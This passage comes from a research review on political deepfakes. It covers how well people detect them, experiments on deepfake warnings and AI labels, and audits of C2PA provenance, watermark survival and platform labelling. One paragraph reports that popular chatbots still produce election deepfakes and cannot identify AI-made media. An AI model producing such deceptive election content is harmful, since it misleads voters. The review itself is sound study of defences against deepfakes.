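All of these experiments predate the latest video generators. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise fake videos from seven models released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of someone speaking in public. They identified 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in two collections made with other techniques, such as face swaps and lip-sync.

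Participants were better at spotting the new fakes than the researchers suggest when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance. Participants wrongly called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the new fakes from real footage, they would have called about 24% of those fake too, so the higher figure shows they were still picking up some clues. One model did reach that level when it started from the first frame of a real video, with people identifying just 25.2% of its clips. They caught more than three-quarters of those made by Grok Imagine.

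Mistaking real footage for AI matters more to the liar's dividend than the reverse, because a politician who wants to disown a real video needs only that mistake. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers judged 36 silent clips of films, historical scenes and landscapes. They took 36% of the real clips for AI, and more than half of the real landscapes. *Synthetic Realities* concludes that people lean towards assuming that footage is synthetic. Its results don't support this, because half of the clips were AI and viewers labelled less than half of all the clips as AI, mistaking some real clips for AI and some AI clips for real.

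Video probably gives less protection against a false denial now than it did in 2021, because people have heard of deepfakes, have seen good ones, and know they can't rely on their own eyes. But there is usually other evidence to support a clip. If three reporters filmed the same speech and a hundred people heard it, the quality of AI video hardly matters. Falsely calling a recording fake should work best when it is a single leak from an unknown source and no witness is willing to speak. Schiff and co-authors removed news banners and other signs of the source from their clips, so their experiments may understate how well a video from a trusted broadcaster would hold up. Repeating their 2022 experiment with today's viewers, and varying the amount of supporting evidence, would be a better guide to how well false denials work than any test of whether people can spot fakes.

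### From an online survey to an election

An experiment pays people to watch a video they might otherwise have scrolled past, so the effect it measures applies only to people who see the video. If a fake lowered support by five percentage points among viewers, and 2% of voters watched it, support across the electorate would fall by 0.1 points. Where 40,000 people vote, that is 40 votes, which would seldom change a result but is more than the 14 votes by which Cara Hunter kept her seat in Northern Ireland.

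The people who see a fake online also differ from those who see it in an experiment. Random assignment puts the Pelosi video in front of her supporters, whose opinion of her fell the most. A hostile account on X would mostly show it to people who already disliked her, and such people hardly reacted in the experiment. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the damage done by unpaid posts. This is less of a problem for television ads, which reach both supporters and opponents.

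Other features of real feeds could make fakes more persuasive than they are in a survey. Ching and colleagues cite an experiment where a high view count made a video seem more credible. Mohamed found that people in Sudan judged a fake recording mainly by its source and their own politics. Many experiments remove these cues.

Another weakness is that none of the 22 studies in the review followed participants over a longer period. The Pelosi and Buma experiment followed its participants for a week, which is still short compared with a campaign. Researchers worry about a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a claim but gradually forget why they rejected it, so its influence grows. The fading seen in the Pelosi experiment is evidence against a strong sleeper effect within a week, but not over several months.

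The quality of the fakes also matters. The Pelosi and Buma videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors, and viewers may have noticed. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, run with Americans in 2023, that tested an educational video about viruses. Visual distortions and the flaws left by deepfake software made the video less credible, but people learned about as much from it. Today's cleaner fakes would probably deceive more people than those of 2021. It is harder to predict whether they would also do more harm to reputations, since the clumsy ones did harm largely without being believed.

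Hardly any of this research measures votes. The review by Ching and colleagues found no study of voting choice or any other real-life behaviour. This is partly because researchers can't ethically spend months deceiving voters about a candidate on the ballot.

Field experiments on other political content show what a better design could look like. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. It used quizzes with rewards to encourage some to follow progressive-minded video creators and others to follow non-political ones, then combined surveys over about five months with browsing histories, donations and voter records. Following the progressive creators made people more politically engaged and moved their policy views to the left.

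By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which prolonged covert persuasion by AI barely changed people's opinions. Neither experiment used deepfakes, but together they suggest that a single viewing in a survey is a poor guide to the effects of months of exposure. People chose to keep watching the creators and may have come to trust them, unlike viewers of an attack ad.

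Researchers could study deepfake ads that campaigns air, without deceiving anyone. American campaigns buy television time by region, so the same ad can run far more often in one county than in a neighbouring county in the same state. Comparing how the two counties' votes changed from one election to the next would give a rough estimate of the ad's effect, if the campaigns otherwise treated the counties alike.

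## Experiments on warnings and AI labels

In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, people saw the fact-check after watching the deepfake. A platform that has already identified a video as fake can warn people before they watch it. In most of the several experiments that tested such warnings, the warnings weakened the deepfake's influence but did not remove it.

### A fake confession with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data.

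The first two experiments used a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. An actor played Carter in a real version, and the researchers made the deepfake by swapping in another actor's face. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words, so the answers of people who saw it provided a baseline for opinions of Carter.

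Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". They used the same scale to judge whether the video was a deepfake.

Experiment 2, run in April 2023, tested both warnings on both the deepfake and the real confession. The table gives the average ratings.

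| Warning | Deepfake: is Carter guilty? | Deepfake: is it fake? | Real video: is Carter guilty? | Real video: is it fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, close to "impossible to say". A viewer who entirely disregarded the deepfake should end up near that figure, so the effect of the video is the distance above it:

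effect without a warning = 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43

effect after the specific warning = 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91

share left = 0.91 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 37%

The specific warning therefore removed about 63% of the effect, but only 34 people saw the deepfake with that warning, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nine-tenths. The result also depends on the measure. Clark and Lewandowsky asked people to explain their ratings, and counted those who thought Carter guilty because of what he said in the video. Without a warning, 86.5% did so, compared with 47.1% after the specific warning and 10.4% in the control group. By that count, the warning removed about half of the effect.

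The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific one, but it did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. They seem to have trusted the confession less without deciding it was fake. The groups were so small, however, that either warning could be better than the other at lowering the rating, by most of a point.

Experiment 3, run in Britain in September 2024, replaced the bribe with a lesser offence. In a two-minute video, a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to eating meat. The researchers generated the video with AI from a three-minute recording of an actor. Among those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% believed, based on what she said, that she had eaten meat. The specific warning reduced that to 56%.

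### Why people still believed the confession

The video seems to have influenced even participants who believed the warning. In Experiment 1, 52 of the 75 people who received a warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but those 52 still gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. More than half of them cited his confession as a reason to think him guilty. The warned group as a whole also considered him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

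This looks like the continued influence effect, although some of it may be sensible caution. Clark and Lewandowsky grouped "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" together when they coded whether people thought the video was fake. A viewer who thinks a platform's warning is probably right still has some reason to suspect Carter. Only someone certain that the video was fake should give Carter the same rating as the control group.

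Clark and Lewandowsky raise the further problem of "nested fiction", in which a fictional man appears in a fake video inside an invented story. Audiences routinely judge a film character guilty of crimes that no one committed, and some participants may likewise have treated the confession as part of the plot. The researchers can't rule this out, though none of the written explanations suggested it. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the damage to Pelosi and Buma, who are real people, also persisted after a fact-check.

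The first two experiments also excluded anyone who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. This would have removed people who stopped listening once they learned that the video was fake, the very people on whom a warning works best. The exclusion probably did little to distort the 63% figure, because the group that saw the deepfake without a warning ended up almost as small, with 37 people.

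### A larger test with a discredited witness

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the test with far more people and excluded nobody from the analysis. Each of the two experiments had 1,250 British participants, about 250 per group.

Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who said she had seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Unlike Carter, Whittaker did not appear in the video. The control group saw no video. The warning said that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". It stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds.

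In the first experiment, the warning again lowered the guilt ratings, but they remained well above those of the control group. The warning removed roughly 40% of the video's effect, an estimate calculated from the published test statistics.

The researchers also gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. Participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable, were less likely to think it fake, and thought Whittaker guiltier after watching it. The researchers had expected British listeners to trust the Indian accent less, because earlier research had found that people rate foreign-accented speakers as less credible. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may hear the flaws in an artificial voice more easily when they know the accent well. The accent made no clear difference to how well the warning worked.

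In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as Anjalikumaraswamy Srinivasan, a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. The socialite's name was also longer and less familiar, which may have had its own effect. The warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.7 standard deviations when the witness was the doctor but by only about 0.3 when she was the socialite, presumably because fewer people had believed the socialite to begin with.

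With the doctor as witness, the warning alone removed roughly a third of the video's effect. The warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the effect that the doctor's video had without a warning. People who had good reason to think the video was fake and the witness dishonest still considered Whittaker much more likely to be guilty than did people who had seen no video.

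A clear warning seems to remove between a third and two-thirds of a deepfake's influence on judgements of guilt, and the larger samples point to the lower end. The difference may also come from the stories, since the crash had no known culprit and the video supplied the only name. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in their account of an event and will fill it with a doubtful explanation if they have no other. If they are right, a notice that says who made a fake and why might work better than one that only calls it a deepfake, but none of these experiments tested that kind of notice.

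### Labels on ordinary posts

Platforms typically label AI content with a line of small text beside or under the post, and few delay a video for five seconds to show a warning. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023 that tested small-text labels on 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already called misleading, and said how likely they were to share it. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

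Every label reduced belief slightly. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The only statistically significant difference between labels was between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated". In the second experiment, a label that described the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34.

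Sharing depended more on the label's wording. "False" and "Manipulated" made people less willing to share the post, while "AI-Generated" made no clear difference in either experiment. A person may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, and learning that AI made it doesn't remove either reason. *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-generated videos, likewise found that a label made the videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share.

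Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. But labels can also reduce belief in true content. In Altay and Gilardi (2024), *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. The label made headlines seem less accurate, and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done the whole job with no human involved, not that the headline was false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 people in all. Labelling an AI image reduced belief in the post and willingness to share it even when the claim was true.

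The news site The Debrief describes an experiment on more than 400 people in which an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Perhaps some readers regard AI as an impartial source on scientific questions. This experiment was much smaller than the others, which found no such reversal, so it is weak evidence that labels make political falsehoods more credible.

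### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged opinions

A label can change what people think of a message without changing how much it influences their views. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news-style article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Unlike most samples in this field, this one was drawn at random from the adult population, so its averages are a better guide to the country as a whole.

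The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in learning more. It hardly changed support for basic income or concern about misinformation in general. Among participants who had first read a short neutral text about generative AI, perceived accuracy fell by roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for the others. The label's effect may therefore shrink as people become familiar with AI.

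Wang and colleagues find the stable support encouraging because it suggests that a government could label its AI-assisted leaflets without making them less persuasive. The same result is discouraging for anyone who hopes labels will protect voters from persuasion. But the experiment had no group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the article persuaded anybody, and therefore whether there was any persuasion for the label to undo.

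*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* measured participants' views both before and after they read an AI-written message about a policy. The messages moved those views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of those told that an AI had written the message believed the label, yet their views moved only about one point less than those of people told that a human expert had written it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and allowing for chance it was at most about 2.9 points, less than a third of the total effect.

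These results don't transfer directly to deepfakes. Learning who wrote an argument for basic income doesn't change how good the argument is, but a recorded confession is evidence only if the person really made it. An AI label should therefore reduce the influence of a deepfake more than that of an essay. The larger effects in the Carter and Whittaker experiments are consistent with this, although their warnings were also far more prominent.

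### "Made with AI" and "false"

Viewers can't tell from an accurate "made with AI" label whether a claim is true. Some stop believing a true story because it has an AI illustration, while others treat the label as a technical detail and share a false story anyway. Better detection won't solve either problem, because both arise when the label is correct. The main attraction of these labels is that software can apply them at scale without anyone investigating the claim. The EU requires this kind of disclosure for deepfakes.

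A "false" label answers the viewer's main question, whether the content is true, but fact-checkers need time to establish that, and a fake can spread widely before they finish. They also make mistakes, and viewers who distrust them may ignore a correct verdict. Even when viewers believe a correct verdict, the fake still influences them somewhat, as it did the people who accepted that Carter's confession was a deepfake.

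The wording may matter less than these differences suggest. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan compared the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" on Instagram-style posts and found that they reduced perceived authenticity almost equally, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively. They suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful. But the "Misleading" label also carried small print stating that AI had made the image, so the experiment did not compare a label about origin with one only about truth. It also did not measure sharing, where Wittenberg and colleagues found the clearest difference.

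A mistaken label does more harm the more definite it is. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some people saw Carter's genuine video confession after a warning that it was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 among those who saw it with no warning. Relative to the control group's rating, the false warning removed about 36% of the genuine video's effect. In Experiment 3 the fall was smaller, from 2.00 to 1.56, and may have been due to chance. A politician caught on a genuine recording would have a lot to gain from persuading a platform to label it a deepfake, since viewers may trust the platform more than they trust him.

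### Warnings that cast doubt on real footage

Public campaigns about deepfakes usually give generic warnings, because nobody can know in advance which videos people will see. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 that tested such a warning. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that software could now make people appear to say things they never said.

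The first experiment used a fictional politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half of the 1,396 participants saw a real video of an actor playing the politician, and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. On a seven-point scale, a warning increased belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video. The warning made people more suspicious but no better at telling the deepfake from the real video.

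The second experiment used genuine 2002 footage of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants in the analysis knew his party, so the clip was likely to surprise them. The generic warning about deepfakes was true, but it raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also cut by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

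Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning did not make people more likely to call the real video of Carter a fake. Its wording was less alarming than Ternovski and colleagues', and by 2023 it may have told people nothing new. But the warning did lower Carter's guilt rating after the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend that platforms avoid generic warnings altogether.

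Most people cannot identify a deepfake even when warned that they will see one, if the warning doesn't say which clip is fake. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), 1,093 people in Britain watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Among those given no warning, 32.9% of people whose set included a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, about the same as the 34.1% of people who saw only genuine clips. A third group was told that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of that group picked the deepfake alone, and 45% picked more than one clip.

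The test was hard because participants had to judge all five clips correctly, and the words "at least one" encouraged them to choose several. Those who chose a single clip were right 39.3% of the time, about twice the rate of random guessing but still far too low to do without a label on the specific video. Lewis and colleagues conclude that warnings will work only if viewers trust whoever issues them.

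Viewers may rely more on what they see in a video than on a warning about it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's third experiment, 30 of the 50 people warned about the deepfake agreed that it was one. Only six of them mentioned the warning when they explained why, while 24 pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. If people accept a warning mainly because they can find a flaw that confirms it, warnings could become less convincing as deepfakes improve. However, many people who received the false warning about Carter's real confession also believed it, so people who expect flaws may see them even in real videos.

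Training may avoid the general loss of trust. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested short lessons on 1,200 Americans. Some lessons taught people to look for particular errors in AI images, such as inconsistent lighting. The lessons improved people's ability to recognise deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without making them more suspicious of real ones.

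### What viewers infer from a missing label

Labels can also make unlabelled posts seem more authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this implied authenticity effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users, mostly young and well educated. Everyone saw 12 posts, mainly about politics, half with AI images and half with genuine photographs. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images carried one.

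A label reduced the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who saw labels, the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about 0.019. This implied authenticity effect was real but only about a fifth as large as the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

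Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many fakes the platform catches. If those two figures held everywhere, labels would reduce overall belief in AI images once the labelled share passed a break-even point:

break-even share = 0.019 ÷ (0.019 + 0.091) ≈ 17%

A platform that labelled one AI image in ten would then make the others slightly more convincing and do net harm, while one that labelled half would do net good. This calculation assumes that people see labelled and unlabelled fakes equally often. It also assumes that the credibility unlabelled images gain is fixed, although it would presumably grow as labels became more common, because users would have more reason to take a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

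The 17% figure may also be too pessimistic, because it uses the average gain for all unlabelled images. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a clear gain of 0.024 for genuine photographs, but the gain for unlabelled AI images was only 0.011 and could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains was also too small to be sure of. If the difference is real, much of the implied authenticity effect consists of people becoming more confident in real pictures, which is what labels are supposed to achieve.

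*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) examined whether AI labels protect people against false claims illustrated with pictures. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but people became more receptive to false claims that came with human-made ones. People would then be more likely to believe a false new caption on a real photograph of an old riot.

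### The case for a partial remedy

None of these side effects shows that labels are useless. A measure that fails to protect most individuals can still be worthwhile across a large audience. Suppose three million people see a fake confession that would turn 30,000 of them against the candidate. A warning that removed a third of the effect would save the candidate about 10,000 supporters, for very little money. The warning achieved roughly that reduction in the less favourable of the two experiments by Spearing and colleagues.

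A small reduction in sharing can also cause a much larger reduction in a post's total audience. If every 100 people who see a post bring in 90 new viewers by sharing it, and those viewers share it at the same rate, the post will eventually reach ten times its original audience. If a label cut sharing by a tenth, each 100 viewers would bring in only 81 more, and the total would fall by nearly half, to about 5.3 times the original audience. This benefit probably requires a label that says the content is false or misleading, since "AI-Generated" had no clear effect on sharing. It also depends on people behaving as they tell researchers they would, and it is smaller on platforms where recommendation software, rather than sharing, brings in most of the audience.

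Labels in real feeds will often do less than these experiments suggest. Some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had not noticed the label at first, even when looking at a single post. A warning that covers the video until the viewer taps through it would be harder to miss, though platforms may be reluctant to interrupt people so often. Reserving such warnings for realistic fakes of identifiable people would limit the interruptions and keep them off harmless illustrations.

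Clark and Lewandowsky go further and conclude that governments and platforms should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Their results support removal where even a small effect that persists after labelling would be unacceptable, as with a fabricated confession released on the eve of a vote. But removal requires the same certainty as labelling that a video is fake, and wrongly removing a genuine recording does more harm than wrongly labelling it, because a labelled recording stays available for others to check. When a platform is unsure, or has decided to leave a political video up, its realistic alternative to an imperfect label is to leave the video unlabelled.

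## Tests of watermarks, provenance records and platform labelling

The experiments on labels used labels that were already in place. On a real platform, an automatic label usually appears only if the AI tool marks its output, the mark survives until the platform checks for it, and the platform decides to show a notice. Audits since late 2025 have found failures at each step, although platforms did much better in September 2026 than a year earlier.

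### From the generator to the viewer

Suppose someone uses a commercial tool that follows the C2PA standard to make a fake video of a senator taking a bribe. The tool computes a hash of the finished file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one byte of the file did. It then creates a record containing the hash, the tool's name and a statement that AI made the video, and signs the record with its maker's secret key. Anyone can use the maker's public certificate to check that the signature matches the record and the hash matches the file. The tool may also embed a watermark in the pixels.

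The provenance record is most at risk during upload. Platforms usually compress a video again so that it plays on phones and slow connections, and this changes the bytes the signature protects. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that re-encoding or resizing a file removes the record or makes it invalid. A platform therefore has to read the record before compressing the file. If it doesn't, a watermark may survive because it is part of the picture. Some watermarks carry a number that points to a copy of the record in a database, so the platform can still look up the file's history.

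Even a platform that has found a mark may put the notice in a description that viewers have to open, or show nothing.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the file and that the signed parts have not changed since. It doesn't show that the events in the video happened, because a camera can put an equally valid signature on footage of a real speech, an actor's performance or a screen playing a deepfake.

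*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), describes exceptions even to the narrower guarantee. The standard lets toolmakers leave parts of a file unsigned, for example so that a photographer can delete a location for privacy. The researchers changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and an approved checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. They also replaced the time stamp on a signed image, and found that approved tools sometimes gave conflicting results on whether the same file was valid. They advise against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet. The January 2026 version of the standard included some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

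These weaknesses matter more for proving that footage is genuine than for labelling AI content, because people can often avoid an AI label by posting a file with no record instead of forging one.

### What platforms labelled

Four audits posted AI-made test content and noted which posts received a label.

| Audit | Test content | Platforms | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 posts (33%) |
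| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video, posted once on each platform | Eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube | One post |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | The same five as in October | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 uploads (61%) |

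In the first audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, Pinterest performed best but labelled only 55% of the AI content. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters used a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried a C2PA record. Only YouTube displayed a notice, which did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the record. The test showed that none of them fully supported the standard, but one video is not enough to estimate a labelling rate.

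Indicator found that by March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, while YouTube labelled roughly half of the test content and TikTok about a third. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, many of the failures occurred because platforms could not read the tags that AI tools attached. Meta's tool used an older kind of tag, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA. Instagram seemed to read only the older tag, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's version of C2PA. Labelling worked well where a platform's system matched the AI company's. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, for example, labelled every OpenAI file.

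In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten popular AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files and checked for labels 24 hours later. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. YouTube, which received only videos, had labelled 5 of 8.

The two most recent audits used different tools, so their overall rates are not comparable. But in September Instagram labelled all five of the files that came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. That would be very unlikely if it still labelled only one in seven. Labelling can evidently get worse too, since YouTube missed an OpenAI video in September after labelling all of them in March.

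Two of the 17 files, both from the company Luma, had a visible logo but no machine-readable mark. Platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads (65%) that had a machine-readable mark. YouTube and Instagram each labelled one of the Luma files anyway, which suggests they also use some other kind of detection. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026.

Test files go straight from the tool to the platform, whereas a real deepfake may first pass through an editing app and several other accounts. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 real posts by hand. They found 400 of these by searching for words such as "war", "Trump" and "migrants". Of those 400, 43 met the EU's definition of a deepfake, a definition that also covers realistic scenes showing no real person. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had an AI label from the platform or the poster. With so few posts, the true rate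 could plausibly be between 20% and 48%.

Half of the deepfakes with available view counts had at least 160,000 views. That is far more than the typical AI image got on X during Canada's election, but the sample came from posts that the platforms were recommending, so popular posts were more likely to be included.

Some labels are also easy to miss. In the full collection of 10,722 posts, 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the description. TikTok and X put all of theirs where viewers could see them directly.

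### How well watermarks survive

Rijsbosch and colleagues re-downloaded their test posts where they could and found that platforms had removed most of the original marks. The main exceptions were marks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect. Google's tool detects SynthID, an invisible watermark, so this is evidence from real platforms that a watermark can outlast a signed record.

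Laboratory results for still images are also good. A survey of security threats, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts SynthID's robustness at over 99% for common edits. Cropping does more damage to some watermarks. *Where is the Watermark?* (2025) describes an image watermark that software still detected more than 90% of the time after up to 30% of the picture was removed. With half removed, the rate fell to between 76% and 91%, depending on the type of image.

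Video watermarks have to survive changes over time as well as within each frame. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) reports tests of one design on three clips. The watermark survived ordinary compression, halving the resolution and a change of frame rate, but under heavier compression the software could verify it in only one clip. After cropping or rotation, detection was little better than chance. A variant of the design survived moderate cropping but failed when the frame rate changed. Three clips are too few to estimate how often the watermark would fail on a real platform, but the trade-off between resisting cropping and resisting frame-rate changes makes it hard to build one watermark that survives both.

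Filming a screen with a phone combines several of these changes, because the new video is usually tilted, cropped and compressed again. Some image watermarks, such as StegaStamp, can survive printing and re-photographing, but Kazempourradi and colleagues describe the independent evidence for video as thin. They recommend combining watermarks with fingerprints, which identify a copy by comparing it with a registry of known files. The two methods together identified 69% of the copies in a set of altered images.

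These tests mostly measure what survives ordinary sharing. Deliberate removal of a watermark is harder to prevent, and the survey concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the system.

A surviving watermark is also useful only to someone who can read it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with AI tools. Seven companies appeared to have none, and only one of the available detectors recognised every test image from its own company's tool. Chatbots are not a substitute for these detectors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that most popular chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

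### False alarms

A detector can also report a watermark that isn't there. This matters in politics because a false warning reduced the effect of a real confession by about a third in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment.

Even a low error rate matters when most uploads are genuine:

share of alarms that are right = marked share × detection rate ÷ (marked share × detection rate + unmarked share × false alarm rate)

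If 5% of uploads carry a watermark and the detector finds 99% of them, about 98% of alarms would be right at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Most of the tests in Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) used that rate. Kazempourradi and colleagues found much higher rates for TrustMark, an openly available watermark whose standard detector responded to between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. Even at 5.9%, fewer than half of the alarms would be right. The researchers recommend checking for the specific number a file should contain, rather than for any TrustMark signal.

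Advertised error rates can also mislead. A watermark's pattern depends on a secret key, and a company typically uses one key for all its content. Dao, Wu and colleagues point out in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) that many published guarantees hold only on average across all possible keys. If nine keys in ten never caused a false alarm and the tenth flagged 10% of genuine pictures, the average false-alarm rate would be 1%, but a company using the tenth key would have ten times that rate.

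Researchers tested three image watermarks, not including Google's, with 1,000 keys each and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%. On whichever set of pictures gave the worst result, between 4% and 12% of keys had a false alarm rate above 1.5%. Adjusting each detector on a collection of everyday photographs helped with similar photographs but often worsened results for other material, such as chest X-rays. In the worst case, 40% of keys then exceeded 1.5%. Companies can avoid most false alarms on images by using a much stricter threshold, which brought every key below 1.5% and still caught at least 99.9% of watermarked images.

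People whose genuine work receives an AI label also need a way to object. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system has added, but not one based on more reliable evidence.

### Tools that leave no mark

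All this depends on the toolmaker cooperating. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company controls the output. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists local use of open-source tools among the situations where provenance schemes fail. Some developers can build a watermark into the model itself, which makes it harder to switch off, but this doesn't affect unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

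Commercial tools also have gaps in labelling, though some are closing. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor a C2PA record. The video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 had a C2PA record.

Defenders of labelling can reply that the system is young, and that most AI content comes from popular tools and from people with no reason to hide how they made it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading advocate of C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the records without displaying them, and predicted that more would begin displaying them. The later audits support his prediction. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that even incomplete labelling now covers a substantial amount of content.

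However, the newness of the technology is becoming a weaker excuse for these failures. TikTok and LinkedIn promised in 2024 to label AI video using C2PA, but in September 2026 TikTok still missed both OpenAI files, which carried C2PA records. Platforms failed on about a third of the marked files in these tests, even though the uploader had not tried to hide anything.

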